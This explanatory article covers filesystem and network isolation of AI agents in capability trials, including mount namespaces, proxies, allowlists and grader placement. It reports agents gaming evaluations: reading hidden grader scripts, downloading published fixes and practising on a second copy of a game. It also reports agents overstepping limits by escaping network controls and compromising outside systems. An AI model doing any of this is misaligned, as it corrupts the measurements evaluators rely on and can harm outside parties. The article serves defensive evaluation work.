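# Filesystem and network isolation of AI agents in capability trials: what a sandbox can and cannot establish

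## What an isolated capability trial is and which claims it is asked to support

A capability trial gives an AI agent a set of tasks to measure what it can do. The agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands and read their results, so it can search a codebase, edit files and run tests, whereas a model alone could only write text. Its commands usually run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Evaluators restrict access partly to prevent the agent from doing damage and partly to stop it from looking up the answers.

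An agent can often look up the answer, because many tasks come from problems with public solutions. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" to mean that a model gets hold of information that improperly reveals the solution. This raises the score without any gain in the skill that the trial should measure. They distinguish this from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Isolation mainly affects solution contamination.

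### One bug fix, part by part

The public set of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. In one task, the agent must change Tutanota, an encrypted mail client, so that it converts errors from the cryptography library into its own error type, which lets the code handling credentials react properly. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, such a task consists of a written instruction, a packaged environment with the source code as it stood before the fix, the reference solution (the patch that fixed the problem in the real project), hidden tests, and a grader that runs those tests and reads their output. The hidden tests come in two lists, which *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) describes for the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified: fail-to-pass tests, which the repair must make succeed, and pass-to-pass tests,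 which it must not break.

The harness is the software that coordinates a run. It starts the sandbox and sends the model the instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text that requests an action, such as a search for every call to the decryption function. The harness has the action carried out, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model stops or the run hits a limit on time or length, and then the grader scores the changed files. The transcript records the messages, commands and results.

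The harness also affects the score. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model weights and 169 bug-fix tasks fixed and changed only harness settings, such as how the harness shortened old command output and responded to repeated failures. When the model had little room in its context, the changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. When it had plenty of room, the two configurations produced similar results on these tasks. Lewis concludes that evaluators should treat the model and harness together as what is being tested.

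### Where each part runs

The agent's commands run inside the sandbox, on a machine that the evaluator controls or rents. A hosted model, which a company offers over the internet, runs on that company's machines, and only requests and replies pass between them and the sandbox. Most of the limits of isolation arise because nobody working from inside the sandbox can inspect the model's weights, confirm which weights produced a reply, or influence how the company computed it.

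The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tools and scorers run outside, and only the work they explicitly send to the container runs there. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the framework's documentation, warns that cutting the container's network therefore doesn't block the connection to the model, or any custom tool that fetches web pages from within the evaluation process. A harness inside the sandbox needs a connection to the model. Dan and colleagues let the sandbox connect only to the model service's hostname while the agent works. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, put a relay between the sandbox and the model service. The relay forwards the requests and adds the provider's credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere.

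A tool's name does not show where it runs, as Hickey (2026) discovered late with *SaltBench*. The benchmark's sandbox blocked the shell tool, and everything the shell started, from reading stored credentials and the harness's own files. But the harness's file-reading tool ran in the harness process, outside the sandbox. Hickey's checks had missed this gap because they read files only from sandboxed processes. In 278 transcripts from one of the task sets, no agent had used the file tool on a forbidden path, so the gap seems to have had no effect there.

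Other tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, such as the shell and the text editor, which the customer's application runs, from server tools, such as web search and page fetching, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A sandbox with no network does not stop a server tool, because the search happens elsewhere and the results come back over the same connection as the model's reply. Anthropic gives the same caution about its desktop client, whose list of permitted destinations does not apply to searches that the inference provider runs.

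An evaluator who has a model's weights can run it without the provider. *Pdb or Not to Be* tested GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, two models with downloadable weights, on its own serving software. This setup has no provider-run search, and no outside company can change the model between runs, but the model still has whatever it learned in training.

### The routes an answer can take

An answer can reach the agent by six routes, and a sandbox acts on only some of them.

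| Route | How it would look in the Tutanota task | What a sandbox does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | The published fix was in the training data | Nothing |
| Prompt | The instruction describes the fix | Nothing, since the harness delivers the prompt |
| Files | The fix sits in the repository's history or in a leftover file | Blocks files outside the sandbox; whatever is inside stays readable |
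| Network | The agent downloads the corrected source code | Blocks it, as far as the policy goes |
| Tools run by the provider | The provider's web search returns the fix | Nothing; the evaluator has to switch the tools off |
| Feedback from the grader | Hidden-test results reach the agent while it can still edit | Helps only if the grader works out of the agent's reach |

The original prompt for the Tutanota task leaked the solution by telling the agent which error-handling block to change and around which function. The repaired prompt states only the required behaviour. Dan and colleagues list this kind of leak as the main defect in 22 tasks, of which they repaired 18 and discarded four. Specifications are evidently hard to distinguish from hints, since 26 of the 45 tasks on which their engineers rejected an auditor's complaint had been reported for leaking the solution.

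Both filesystem and network isolation have failed in practice. CAISI found that agents had taken the solution to an exercise in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from a task configuration file that was accessible by mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install software dependencies, and in two runs OpenAI's o3 used it to read a later version of the code it was supposed to fix.

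An agent that learns which hidden tests fail can adjust its patch until they pass. Preventing this depends mostly on when grading happens and where the results go. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) therefore introduces the grading material only after the agent has finished, and Houlamy and colleagues report results to the operator of the trial, never to the agent.

### Containers, microVMs, and policy versus mechanism

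A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel gives a separate view of files, network interfaces and users, using a feature called namespaces. The processes start from an image, which is a packaged filesystem. In the running example, the image holds the Tutanota source and the libraries it needs. Containers are convenient, and many benchmarks ship as container images. But containers share the host's kernel, so their security depends on how the evaluator configures them. Houlamy and colleagues cite evidence that current models can exploit misconfigured containers.

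A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel; Firecracker is a common example. To reach the host, code must get through the virtual machine layer, which exposes much less to attack than a full shared kernel. Houlamy and colleagues consider this the stronger mechanism, though they also mention agents that found new bugs in virtual machines. The choice matters less for the validity of a score than one might expect, because if the Tutanota fix is in the image, the agent can read it equally well in a microVM and in a container.

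It helps to separate the isolation policy, which lists the files and destinations the agent may reach, from the mechanism that enforces it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, a local proxy and a firewall rule enforce the policy on permitted destinations. The rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy. Either the policy or the mechanism can be at fault. CAISI's stray configuration file was a policy error that no mechanism could have fixed, whereas Hickey had the right policy but a mechanism that covered only some of the tools.

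Two trials can both be called "isolated" under very different policies, so a reader needs a list of what each policy restricts. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory across sessions, separates container filesystems but does not restrict the network. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) restricted the model process with an operating-system policy but left files elsewhere on the machine readable, and it explicitly does not claim total isolation. Inspect accepts a sandbox type named "local", which is the evaluator's ordinary filesystem with no sandbox.

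### Protecting the measurement and protecting the world

Much sandbox engineering is meant to prevent damage rather than to make scores valid. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* names accidental damage to infrastructure by agents as the main current concern, and it reserves strong virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Its protocol grades isolation on three axes: which tools the model has, how well the host is protected against escape, and what the agent can contact over the network.

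The two purposes overlap, but a sandbox can serve one and fail the other. Inspect allows an agent read-only access to host directories but blocks write access. This protects the host, but the measurement is still ruined if a read-only directory holds the reference solutions. Downloading a published fix from a code host also ruins the measurement, though it harms nobody. Conversely, a container with a serious kernel flaw is dangerous, but the flaw doesn't affect the score of an agent that never touched it. Sometimes one failure does both kinds of damage. In July 2026, as Houlamy and colleagues recount, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks.

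### Derived, retrieved and memorised passes

Suppose the agent's Tutanota patch passes every hidden test. The pass is derived if the agent worked out the fix from the instruction and the code. It is retrieved if the agent found the answer during the run, in files or on the network, and memorised if the model reproduced the answer from its training data without looking anything up. Only finding the answer itself makes a pass retrieved; reading the project's documentation is ordinary engineering work. Real runs will often mix these, for instance when a model remembers which file the fix changed and works out the rest.

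The contrast between retrieved and derived fixes comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains models for it. Cursor had an auditing model read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. The other 37% includes both derived and memorised passes, because memorisation, unlike a download, does not reliably show up in a transcript.

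Written as shares of all tasks, an open trial gives

score = derived + retrieved + memorised,

and isolation aims to bring the retrieved term to zero. It does not simply subtract that term. An agent that cannot download the fix still attempts the task, and some of those attempts succeed. In Jain's figures the retrieved passes amount to about 55 of the 87.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max scored with open access, yet the score fell only to 73.0 when Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted the network. So the agent could apparently pass many of the looked-up tasks anyway. Whether it then derived those fixes or remembered them, the lower score does not tell.

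### Four claims

People who cite a score from an isolated trial tend to rely on four separate claims:

- The agent did not read the answer during the run.
- The model did not already know the answer.
- The model tested is the model named.
- A repeat would give the same result.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity roughly requires that the score reflect what the trial set out to measure, so a lookup, a remembered fix or a swapped model would each undermine it. Reproducibility concerns whether repeated trials give similar results. External validity concerns whether results carry over to real conditions,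 and strict isolation can weaken it because people who maintain mail clients have internet access.

A sandbox addresses the question of whether the agent read the answer. The evaluator has most of the relevant evidence: the isolation policy, the tests of its enforcement, the contents of the image, and the transcript.

Whether a model already knew an answer is a separate question from whether it looked the answer up during the trial. CAISI notes that an agent can find a solution at run time even when the benchmark was published after the model's release and so couldn't have been in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, and blocking network access doesn't prevent a model from using a fix it saw in training. The best evidence of prior knowledge is the training data, which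 the developer holds and rarely discloses.

An evaluator may not know exactly which hosted model they are testing, because they only send a name and receive text. Some names refer to snapshots, which should stay fixed, while others are aliases that the provider may point to a new version. A change in behaviour behind an unchanged name is called provider drift, and even a perfectly sealed sandbox would not detect it.

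The claim about repeats depends on what counts as a repeat. *DreamBench-SWE* treats any edit to the frozen task records, reference solutions, harness code or container recipes as the start of a new experiment. Even with all of these fixed, results can vary, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and its output can depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same moment (the absence of such dependence is called batch invariance). *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* ran thirty combinations of benchmark, agent and condition twice on different dates, for 404 trials in all. Of the matched trials, 4.8% got full marks on one date but not the other. This would presumably happen more often on tasks nearer the limit of what an agent can do.

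## Limiting the files an agent can read

An agent with a shell can open any file that its user account can open, which on an ordinary Linux machine includes most of the disk. If the evaluator keeps the reference solution for the Tutanota task in a folder next to the source code, the agent can find it by listing the directory. Blocking access to sensitive files one by one works only if the evaluator thinks of them all. Linux sandboxes usually start with no files instead, and the evaluator adds what the task needs.

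### Building the file view

Linux arranges all files in a single tree that begins at the root directory, written `/`. It attaches disks and other sources of files to the tree at particular directories, and each attachment is called a mount. The kernel keeps a separate list of mounts for each mount namespace, and every process belongs to one mount namespace. Two processes in different namespaces can therefore open the same path and get different files, or one of them may find no file there.

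To build a sandbox, the harness creates a new mount namespace, either directly or through a tool such as bubblewrap, which the Flatpak packaging system uses to confine desktop applications. The new namespace starts as a copy of the old one, so the process can still see the host's whole filesystem. Many systems also pass new mounts from one namespace to another. The harness or tool has to turn this off, or a disk attached to the host during the trial could appear inside the sandbox.

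The tool then creates an empty filesystem in memory, builds the new tree inside it, makes that tree the root directory and detaches the old root. After that, no path in the sandbox leads to the host's tree, so the agent has only what the tool put into the new one.

Most of the files in a sandbox are supplied through bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing directory visible at a second path without copying it, so a change made at one path shows up at the other. The shell, compilers and system libraries are mounted read-only, because the agent has to run them but has no reason to alter them. The task directory is mounted as writable, so that the grader can collect the agent's edits afterwards. It should be a fresh copy for each run, because otherwise it will still contain the previous agent's work.

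If a directory the agent needs contains a folder it shouldn't see, the tool can mount an empty filesystem over that folder. The original files stay in place, but the path now leads to the empty filesystem.

This cover only works if the agent can't remove it, so the agent has to run as an unprivileged user. An ordinary user can set up the mounts in a user namespace, where a process has administrative rights over its own mounts but not over the host. The tool gives up those rights before it starts the agent and sets a flag that stops any program the agent launches from regaining them. If the agent creates a further namespace, the kernel keeps the inherited mounts locked.

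For the Tutanota task, the finished mount table might look like this:

| Path | What the tool puts there | What a process in the sandbox sees |
|---|---|---|
| `/` | New in-memory filesystem | Only the directories below |
| `/usr` | Read-only bind mount of the tools | Shell, Node.js, git, system libraries |
| `/usr/local/bench` | Empty mount | An empty folder; the evaluator's benchmark software lies underneath |
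| `/work` | Writable bind mount of the task copy | Tutanota's source as it stood before the fix |
| `/home/agent` | New in-memory filesystem | An empty home directory, without the evaluator's logins |
| `/tmp` | New in-memory filesystem | Scratch space that disappears after the run |
| `/proc` | New process filesystem | The sandbox's own processes |
| `/srv/solutions` | Nothing | "No such file or directory" |

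Every process that the agent starts inherits this view of the filesystem, so a script or helper program can access no more files than the shell can. A symbolic link in `/work` to `/srv/solutions` fails because the kernel looks up the target in the sandbox's tree, where that path does not exist. However, the agent's process may still be able to read a file that the harness opened before entering the namespace and left open, so the harness has to close such files first.

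### Why absent is safer than hidden or forbidden

Easier ways to keep an agent away from a file include giving the file an inconspicuous name, telling the agent not to open it, and setting permissions that deny access.

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes Forage, a system in which two agents work on open-ended tasks, such as collecting every product in a category. The Evaluator writes a script that measures how complete the work is, the Planner writes a script that does the work, and neither should see the other's code. The first version hid each script by starting its filename with a dot, which keeps the file out of a default directory listing but does not restrict access to it.

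The logs of the original study showed no breach. But in early experiments for the second version, which still used the dot, a Planner working on a research-level mathematics problem found the Evaluator's script, ran it, and shaped its solution to the script's checks. Xie discovered this in the command logs. Other runs were also affected, because Forage records lessons after each run and passes them to later ones, and a lesson about what the script checked was stored as if it had been learned honestly. Xie excluded the affected experiments from the results and gave each agent a private directory, so that the other agent's code is no longer among the files it can see.

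The breach shows that a clean log is weak evidence that files are protected when the only barrier is a naming convention. The dot at the start of the filenames had seemed adequate until then. One breach isn't enough to estimate how often agents find hidden files.

An instruction not to read certain files has a similar weakness, because it works only if the model follows it in every run. The agent may also break it by accident. For example, if the agent searches the whole disk for the name of an error type, the results could include lines from the reference solution.

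File permissions are much stronger, since the kernel enforces them whatever the agent tries to do. But the evaluator has to set them correctly on every sensitive file, and a "permission denied" error can confirm that a file exists. More importantly, omissions are harder to notice when the evaluator lists the files to forbid rather than the files to mount. Leaving a file off the forbidden list exposes an answer and raises the score without causing an error, whereas leaving one off the mount list usually breaks a compiler or library, which somebody notices.

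*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) applies the same reasoning to automated research. A language model writes code to improve a classifier, and a harness tests the classifier on validation data that the code should never have seen. The harness passes only the exploration data to the code, but it doesn't restrict which files the code can open. If the code guessed the path to the validation data and read it, the statistical test would be meaningless.

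Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox from an unprivileged user namespace and a mount namespace, which requires neither administrator rights nor container software. Inside it, the data directory contains only the exploration data. Validation runs as a separate step once the classifier can no longer change. In an adversarial test, code in the sandbox couldn't read the validation file even when it had the exact path. However, the released system does not yet use this sandbox. Its case studies relied on the weaker separation by arguments, so the adversarial test supports the sandbox but not the case-study results.

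### How DreamBench-SWE lost its first run

Each task in *DreamBench-SWE* spans three sessions on one code project. The first two sessions reveal an arbitrary detail, such as an exact marker that a reviewer wants in exported files. The third requires code that works only if it uses that detail. The benchmark compares memory systems, so the agent is supposed to get the detail from its record of the earlier sessions. But the hidden tests depend on the same detail, so an agent that can read them may pass without using its memory.

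An audit found that agents in the first run could read files outside the task's worktree, which is the checked-out copy of the project's files. It also found that a second model, which processes the memories between sessions, could run from the top of the benchmark's own repository. Hidden tests and reference solutions were therefore accessible. This doesn't show that any agent used them, but the benchmark's author no longer treats the first results as positive evidence. That seems right to me, because a memory score means very little if the remembered detail was also available on disk.

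The rerun put every agent in a Linux container with two mounts from the host:

- the current task's worktree, writable;
- a copy of the home directory of Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, read-only, because the agent needs the login in it to call the model.

The benchmark repository, hidden tests, reference solutions, task records, analysis files and logs are not in the container. The second model runs in its own container, which has the login but not the worktree. If the harness can't set up the isolation, it records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. The hidden tests are still in the repository on the host, and *DreamBench-SWE* warns that a mount added later for debugging could expose them again.

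A minimal filesystem can also make an agent less capable, as it did in this container. The container includes git and the Codex program but neither Python nor the test runner pytest, so the agents could edit the code but couldn't run its Python tests. This limit applied to every memory system, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the absolute scores are for a weaker agent than one that can check its own work.

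One baseline stores the text of each earlier event word for word and gives it back to the agent. Its pass rate fell from about 0.73 before the isolation fix to 0.59 in an intermediate table from an isolated run with a single seed, and then to 0.494 (89 of 180 attempts) in the current version.

The tasks also changed, so this drop does not measure the size of the leak alone. The benchmark grew from 22 tasks to 60, and the additions mostly test things that word-for-word storage handles badly, such as noticing that a later fact has replaced an earlier one. An earlier event stated the needed detail verbatim in 18 of the original 22 tasks, but only 18 of the current 60 test verbatim retention. With the isolation in place, the baseline passed 48 of 54 attempts on those 18 tasks and 41 of 126 on the other 42.

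At that rate, a set with the old mix of tasks would score about 0.73 inside the container even if the baseline failed every task of the other kinds. The change of tasks could therefore explain the whole fall from 0.73 to 0.494. The leak may also have contributed, but these figures can't separate the two effects. Measuring the leak's effect would require running the same tasks with the same model under both file views.

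### What a correct mount table still lets in

A mount table determines which directories the agent can see, but a directory that the agent has good reason to use may contain an answer.

The sandbox's read-only system files can contain the solution to a task. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a popular library, and another tool in the sandbox depends on a later release that includes the fix. Reading installed libraries is normal engineering work, so the agent may come across the fix without looking for it. The evaluator has to search the finished image for other copies of the package, including those installed as dependencies. The project's own repository may also contain the fix in its version history, which needs separate treatment.

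Package managers cache the archives they download, and compilers and test runners cache intermediate results. These caches can outlast the files that produced them. If an evaluator applies the reference solution to confirm that the hidden tests pass and then restores the old source, compiled pieces of the solution may remain in a cache. Evaluators can avoid this by building the agent's image from scratch and never applying the solution in it.

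*DreamBench-SWE* mounts a copied Codex directory so that the agent's program can log in. The agent's commands can probably read whatever the program can, including the login credentials, which may let the agent reach an answer over the network. Houlamy and colleagues' relay removes the need for such a mount by keeping the provider's key outside the sandbox.

Settings can change what a trial tests. Xie restricted the agents to a fixed set of built-in tools, but a development plugin in the user's configuration loaded into every session. Across all runs, the sessions triggered the plugin's skill-checking routine 324 times, though no agent executed any of its skills. Xie argues that comparisons between conditions remain valid because the plugin was present in all of them, and estimates that it added less than 5% to the cost. Another plugin could have given the agents an unintended extra tool.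 An empty home directory with only the necessary settings copied in would have kept such plugins out.

The kernel generates the contents of `/proc` and `/sys` when a process reads them, rather than storing them on disk. If the sandbox exposes the host's `/proc`, an agent may see the command lines of other processes, and possibly the environment variables of those that run under its own account. Both sometimes contain keys or the paths of test files. Giving the sandbox a separate process namespace with its own `/proc` limits the agent's view to the sandbox's processes. The list of mounts can still show where a bind mount came from on the host, and a directory name in that path may reveal the benchmark and the task number. I would therefore use neutral directory names, since a model that recognises the task may also remember its solution.

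A socket is an endpoint through which one process talks to another, and it can appear in the directory tree like a file. If a mounted directory contains the socket of a service running outside the sandbox, the agent may be able to ask that service to open files for it. The agent's mount table doesn't constrain the service, which has its own view of the disk. The unsandboxed file tool in Hickey's benchmark was a similar gap.

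**Datasets inside libraries.** The running example in Sargsyan's study is a classifier for the Wine dataset, a small public table that ships with scikit-learn, a standard Python machine-learning library. The sandbox removes the validation file, but the generated code can still load the full dataset from the library and recover the validation rows. Sargsyan limits the guarantee to data that exists only in files the harness controls, and scans the generated code to check whether it loads the dataset from the library.

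According to Sargsyan, no filesystem boundary can prevent this. That is slightly too strong, because scikit-learn stores the table as a file inside its package, and an evaluator could cover that file with an empty one. But the evaluator would have to know the file was there, and the model might have seen such a widely used table in training anyway, so it is safer to use unpublished validation data.

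### Permissions on other operating systems

Mount namespaces are a Linux feature. macOS has no direct equivalent, and Windows offers a separate file view mainly through its own containers, so trials that cover several operating systems tend to use user accounts and permissions instead.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a framework from Alibaba, had to limit file access for tasks in which the agent receives a running application and builds a copy of it by studying its behaviour. Hidden tests then compare the copy with the original. The benchmark has 50 such tasks for each of Ubuntu Linux, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. The agent must be able to operate the original without reading its code, so the application can't just be left out of the environment.

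The agent runs under a dedicated account with few rights. File permissions on Linux and macOS, and access control lists on Windows, deny this account access to the original's files and the test material. Only approved copies of input files enter the agent's workspace. Before each run, the harness tests these restrictions from the agent's account, and a failed test invalidates the run instead of lowering the model's score. These tests matter more here than with an empty root filesystem, because the protected files are still on the machine and a single wrong permission could expose one.

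*RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that on Android an agent could in principle recover the original application's package, because the application has to be installed on the emulated phone for the agent to operate it. On the web, a site has to send its client code to the browser, so the framework cannot withhold that code from the agent and protects only the reference data for scoring and the tests. If the framework detects that an agent has repackaged the original's files, it caps the score for that task at 0.10.

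Eight of the ten models tested had their highest average score on Android, and the other two on the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored 64.0 on Android and 65.1 on the web, against 48.2 to 59.6 on the three desktop systems. Leaked code would produce this pattern, but so would easier applications or more lenient tests, both of which differ between platforms. The transcripts of the Android runs would be better evidence, because they could show whether any agent searched for the installed package.

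## Cutting or filtering the agent's network access

An evaluator can keep the Tutanota fix off the sandbox's disk, but an agent with internet access can still read it on the public code host where the project published it. Most capability trials test hosted models, so each step the agent takes requires a request to the provider's machines and a reply. In these trials, the evaluator has to keep that connection open while cutting all others.

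### Two ways to reach the model

In one layout, the harness runs outside the sandbox and makes the model calls from there. The sandbox never contacts the model, so it can work without network access.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, uses this layout in Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, as of December 2026, the evaluation loop runs in a trusted process called the runner. The runner sends its requests to a gateway and identifies itself with a short-lived token, so it never holds the provider's key. The sandbox has neither a key nor the gateway's address, and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration contains a key. This protects against unwanted charges and inflated scores, since an agent with a working key could give its task to a stronger model.

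The runner itself has open network access because it must reach the gateway and install packages. Hawk is built on Inspect, so UK AISI's warning about custom tools that fetch web pages also applies to it.

The alternative is to put the whole agent program inside the sandbox. Evaluators often want to test a finished product, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which combines the harness and its tools in one program. That program then has to reach the model from inside the sandbox, usually through a relay like the one Houlamy and colleagues use, while all other network access stays blocked.

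*RECREATIONWORLD*, the Alibaba framework in which agents rebuild running applications, needed such a path on five platforms and ended up with five different arrangements:

- For web tasks, the agent runs in a network namespace with no routes, so it can't send traffic to any outside address. Sockets in the file tree connect it to two relays, one for the local copy of the site it has to rebuild and one for the model. The step that builds the finished site runs without either relay.
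- On Ubuntu, firewall rules let the agent's user account reach only the machine itself and the model service's address and port. The rules apply to that account, so they would not hold an agent that managed to gain administrator rights.
- On macOS, a rule for the whole machine blocks all traffic except a few channels, among them the model proxy and name lookups. The real model key stays in the proxy.
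- On Windows, the firewall blocks outgoing connections by default, with temporary exceptions for the model service and, if necessary, for name lookups. The harness restores the old settings after the run.
- On Android, the agent gets a placeholder instead of the model key, and the build uses libraries downloaded in advance. But the current release does not verify that anything filters outgoing packets, so *RECREATIONWORLD* does not claim hard network isolation there.

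The Android gap is one more reason for care with the benchmark's high Android scores.

Running the harness outside the sandbox is easier to get right, because "no network" is a simple policy to state and test. Running the agent program inside the sandbox tests the product people use, but the isolation policy then has to cover the connection to the model, and what that connection can carry matters a great deal.

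### From no network to open access

Hawk normally runs its sandboxes on Kubernetes, which spreads containers over a cluster of machines. One task may need several containers, which Hawk calls services, such as one for the agent and one for a game server. By default, a sandbox can reach its own services and the cluster's DNS, which turns names into network addresses. It can reach the internet only if someone requests that access.

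| Grade | Setting in Hawk | What the agent's container can reach | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | `network_mode: none` | Nothing, not even DNS | The runner can still start commands and copy files |
| Internal network | A network marked `internal: true` | Services on the same network | Whatever those services hold or pass on |
| Default | No setting | All services of the task, if the task defines no networks of its own | The same, plus DNS |
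| Allowlist | A list of domains or address ranges | The listed hosts, besides the task's services | Everything those hosts offer |
| Open access | `network_mode: bridge` | The whole internet | Any published solution |

A container with no network is still usable, because the runner reaches it through the cluster's control interface. In the Tutanota task, the agent could search the code, edit it and run the project's tests as before. But it could not install a missing library, so the evaluator has to put every dependency into the image in advance. METR also recommends `none` for a container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests, so that it stays unreachable even if the agent's own container is online.

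If a service on an internal network, such as the game server, can fetch web pages on request, the agent can use it to fetch them too. Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox and can't limit it to one service, so it rejects any task that asks for one service to be online and another to be on an internal network only. Otherwise, it would have to connect the second service to the internet without warning. Only `none` keeps a single service offline whatever access the others have.

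Even with open internet access, an agent in Hawk can't reach the evaluator's own cloud network, the address at which a cloud machine collects its credentials, or the containers of another attempt. The block between attempts matters for measurement because agents working on the same task at the same time could otherwise exchange results. Most sandboxes with access to the whole internet bypass Hawk's proxy, so Hawk keeps no log of the pages they requested.

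The evaluation's isolation level determines who chooses the grade of network access. At the standard level, the grade is set in the task's definition, so a benchmark gets internet access if its author requested it. At the strict level, the person running the evaluation names the permitted hosts, and if they name none, Hawk refuses any task whose definition requests internet access. METR recommends the strict level. It is clearly the better default for keeping answers out of the agent's reach, since a benchmark author may have enabled internet access only to make installation easier.

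Most of these guarantees hold only on Kubernetes, where Hawk translates the settings into network rules for the cluster. Evaluators can also run the sandbox in Docker, on Amazon's EC2 virtual machines or on the commercial cloud service Modal. The model's credentials stay out of the sandbox in every case. Docker also removes the network interface under `none`, but it doesn't block traffic between attempts or to the evaluator's cloud network. For EC2 and Modal, METR tells evaluators to verify the isolation before relying on it.

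To tell what a trial's agents could reach, a reader would need to know the sandbox provider, the isolation level and the final rules, not just that the trial "ran in Hawk". Hawk does not yet probe the sandbox automatically before a run, so METR asks operators to read the generated rules themselves when isolation matters.

### How a proxy applies an allowlist

An allowlist usually identifies hosts, such as a package index, by name, but network traffic goes to numeric addresses. One address can serve many websites, and a website's addresses change. Evaluators therefore often block all direct traffic and put a proxy between the sandbox and the internet. A program in the sandbox sends the proxy the name of a host. If the name is on the list, the proxy finds the address and opens the connection. Otherwise, it returns an error.

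The proxy must check that a permitted domain name leads to the intended host. In SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, the agent runs in a container with at most two exits, a model relay and a proxy. The proxy rejects a permitted name if it resolves to an internal address. It also rejects a connection if the encrypted part is addressed to a different host from the one requested. Firewall rules on the machine block the relay and proxy from reaching private addresses, so an agent that took over either of them would gain less.

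Exact lists of permitted hosts are tedious to maintain. Hawk's proxy accepts no wildcards, and a download from Hugging Face needs two hosts besides `hf.co`. Hawk specifies the proxy through environment variables, and a program that ignores these, such as a Java client or ssh, can't reach even the permitted hosts. An agent that spends half its time on a failing installer will score worse for reasons unrelated to its skill at fixing bugs. Before a trial, the evaluator should check that the reference solution can be built and tested through the proxy.

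Network controls can also fail outright, as in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI got past them and reached outside systems.

### A permitted host can serve other purposes

An allowlist controls which sites the agent can reach, but not what it uses them for. If the Tutanota task needs a library from GitHub and the evaluator permits the site, the agent can also reach Tutanota's own repository, which contains the corrected code. A package index poses a similar problem if it carries a later release of the project under test, because the agent can get the fix by installing that release.

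The proxy built by Houlamy and colleagues filters traffic by destination, but a task needs particular operations at those destinations. They call this mismatch a semantic gap. The proxy can't read encrypted traffic, so permitting a domain gives access to the whole service behind it.

Writing to a permitted host can do as much harm as reading from it. An agent that can upload a file to a shared service can leave notes there for a later run. Houlamy and colleagues say agents have reportedly done this with a package mirror. The later agent then starts with information that its sandbox was supposed to withhold. A fresh filesystem for each run doesn't prevent this, because the notes are stored on the shared service. If an evaluator repeats a task twenty times to estimate a success rate, the attempts are also no longer independent.

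Evaluators can narrow the gap by filtering individual requests. Hawk installs its main proxy's certificate in the sandbox, which lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. By default, the proxy allows only request types meant for reading, each with at most one byte of content. It makes an exception for GitHub and two similar sites so that an agent can copy a repository but not upload changes to one. Evaluators can also allow only particular paths, such as a single organisation's repositories, to give the agent access to the library but not to Tutanota.

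METR acknowledges that gaps remain. An address or a header can itself contain data, and some websites change something in response to a request that looks like reading. Two of the networks that Hawk offers for one type of virtual machine use a different proxy, which lets an agent upload data to a permitted package index. Filtering by path also requires the evaluator to know every path where the answer might be. That is realistic for one repository, but much less so for a package index with copies and derivatives of the project.

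The gap exists on internal networks too. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules the agent must work out by playing, and the score depends on how few actions it needs. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) lists three channels that early versions of his harness left open. The agent could find the game's real identifier, search the web, or start a second copy of the program that connects to the game and try out moves that didn't count.

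In one case, an agent seems to have used a second copy of the game. It did not need internet access to do this, because the access it needed to play the game apparently also gave it free practice. The server now rejects a second connection, and Rodionov used no results from the vulnerable versions. He describes the new controls as engineering measures, not as proof that no other loopholes remain.

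The safest way to deal with a risky network destination is to make sure the agent doesn't need it. *RECREATIONWORLD* does this on Android by supplying the build's libraries in advance. An evaluator could do the same for most bug-fixing tasks, though this would require larger images and some preparation.

### Closed-book but not offline

Some tasks need a network connection while the agent works, to install a missing package or because the behaviour being fixed involves a network service. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether memory systems help coding agents, includes such tasks. Its tasks come from public repositories, and with unrestricted web access the agent often downloaded the published fixes, which inflated its success rate. The researchers therefore made the trial closed-book, meaning the agent may not consult outside sources, but left the network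 connected.

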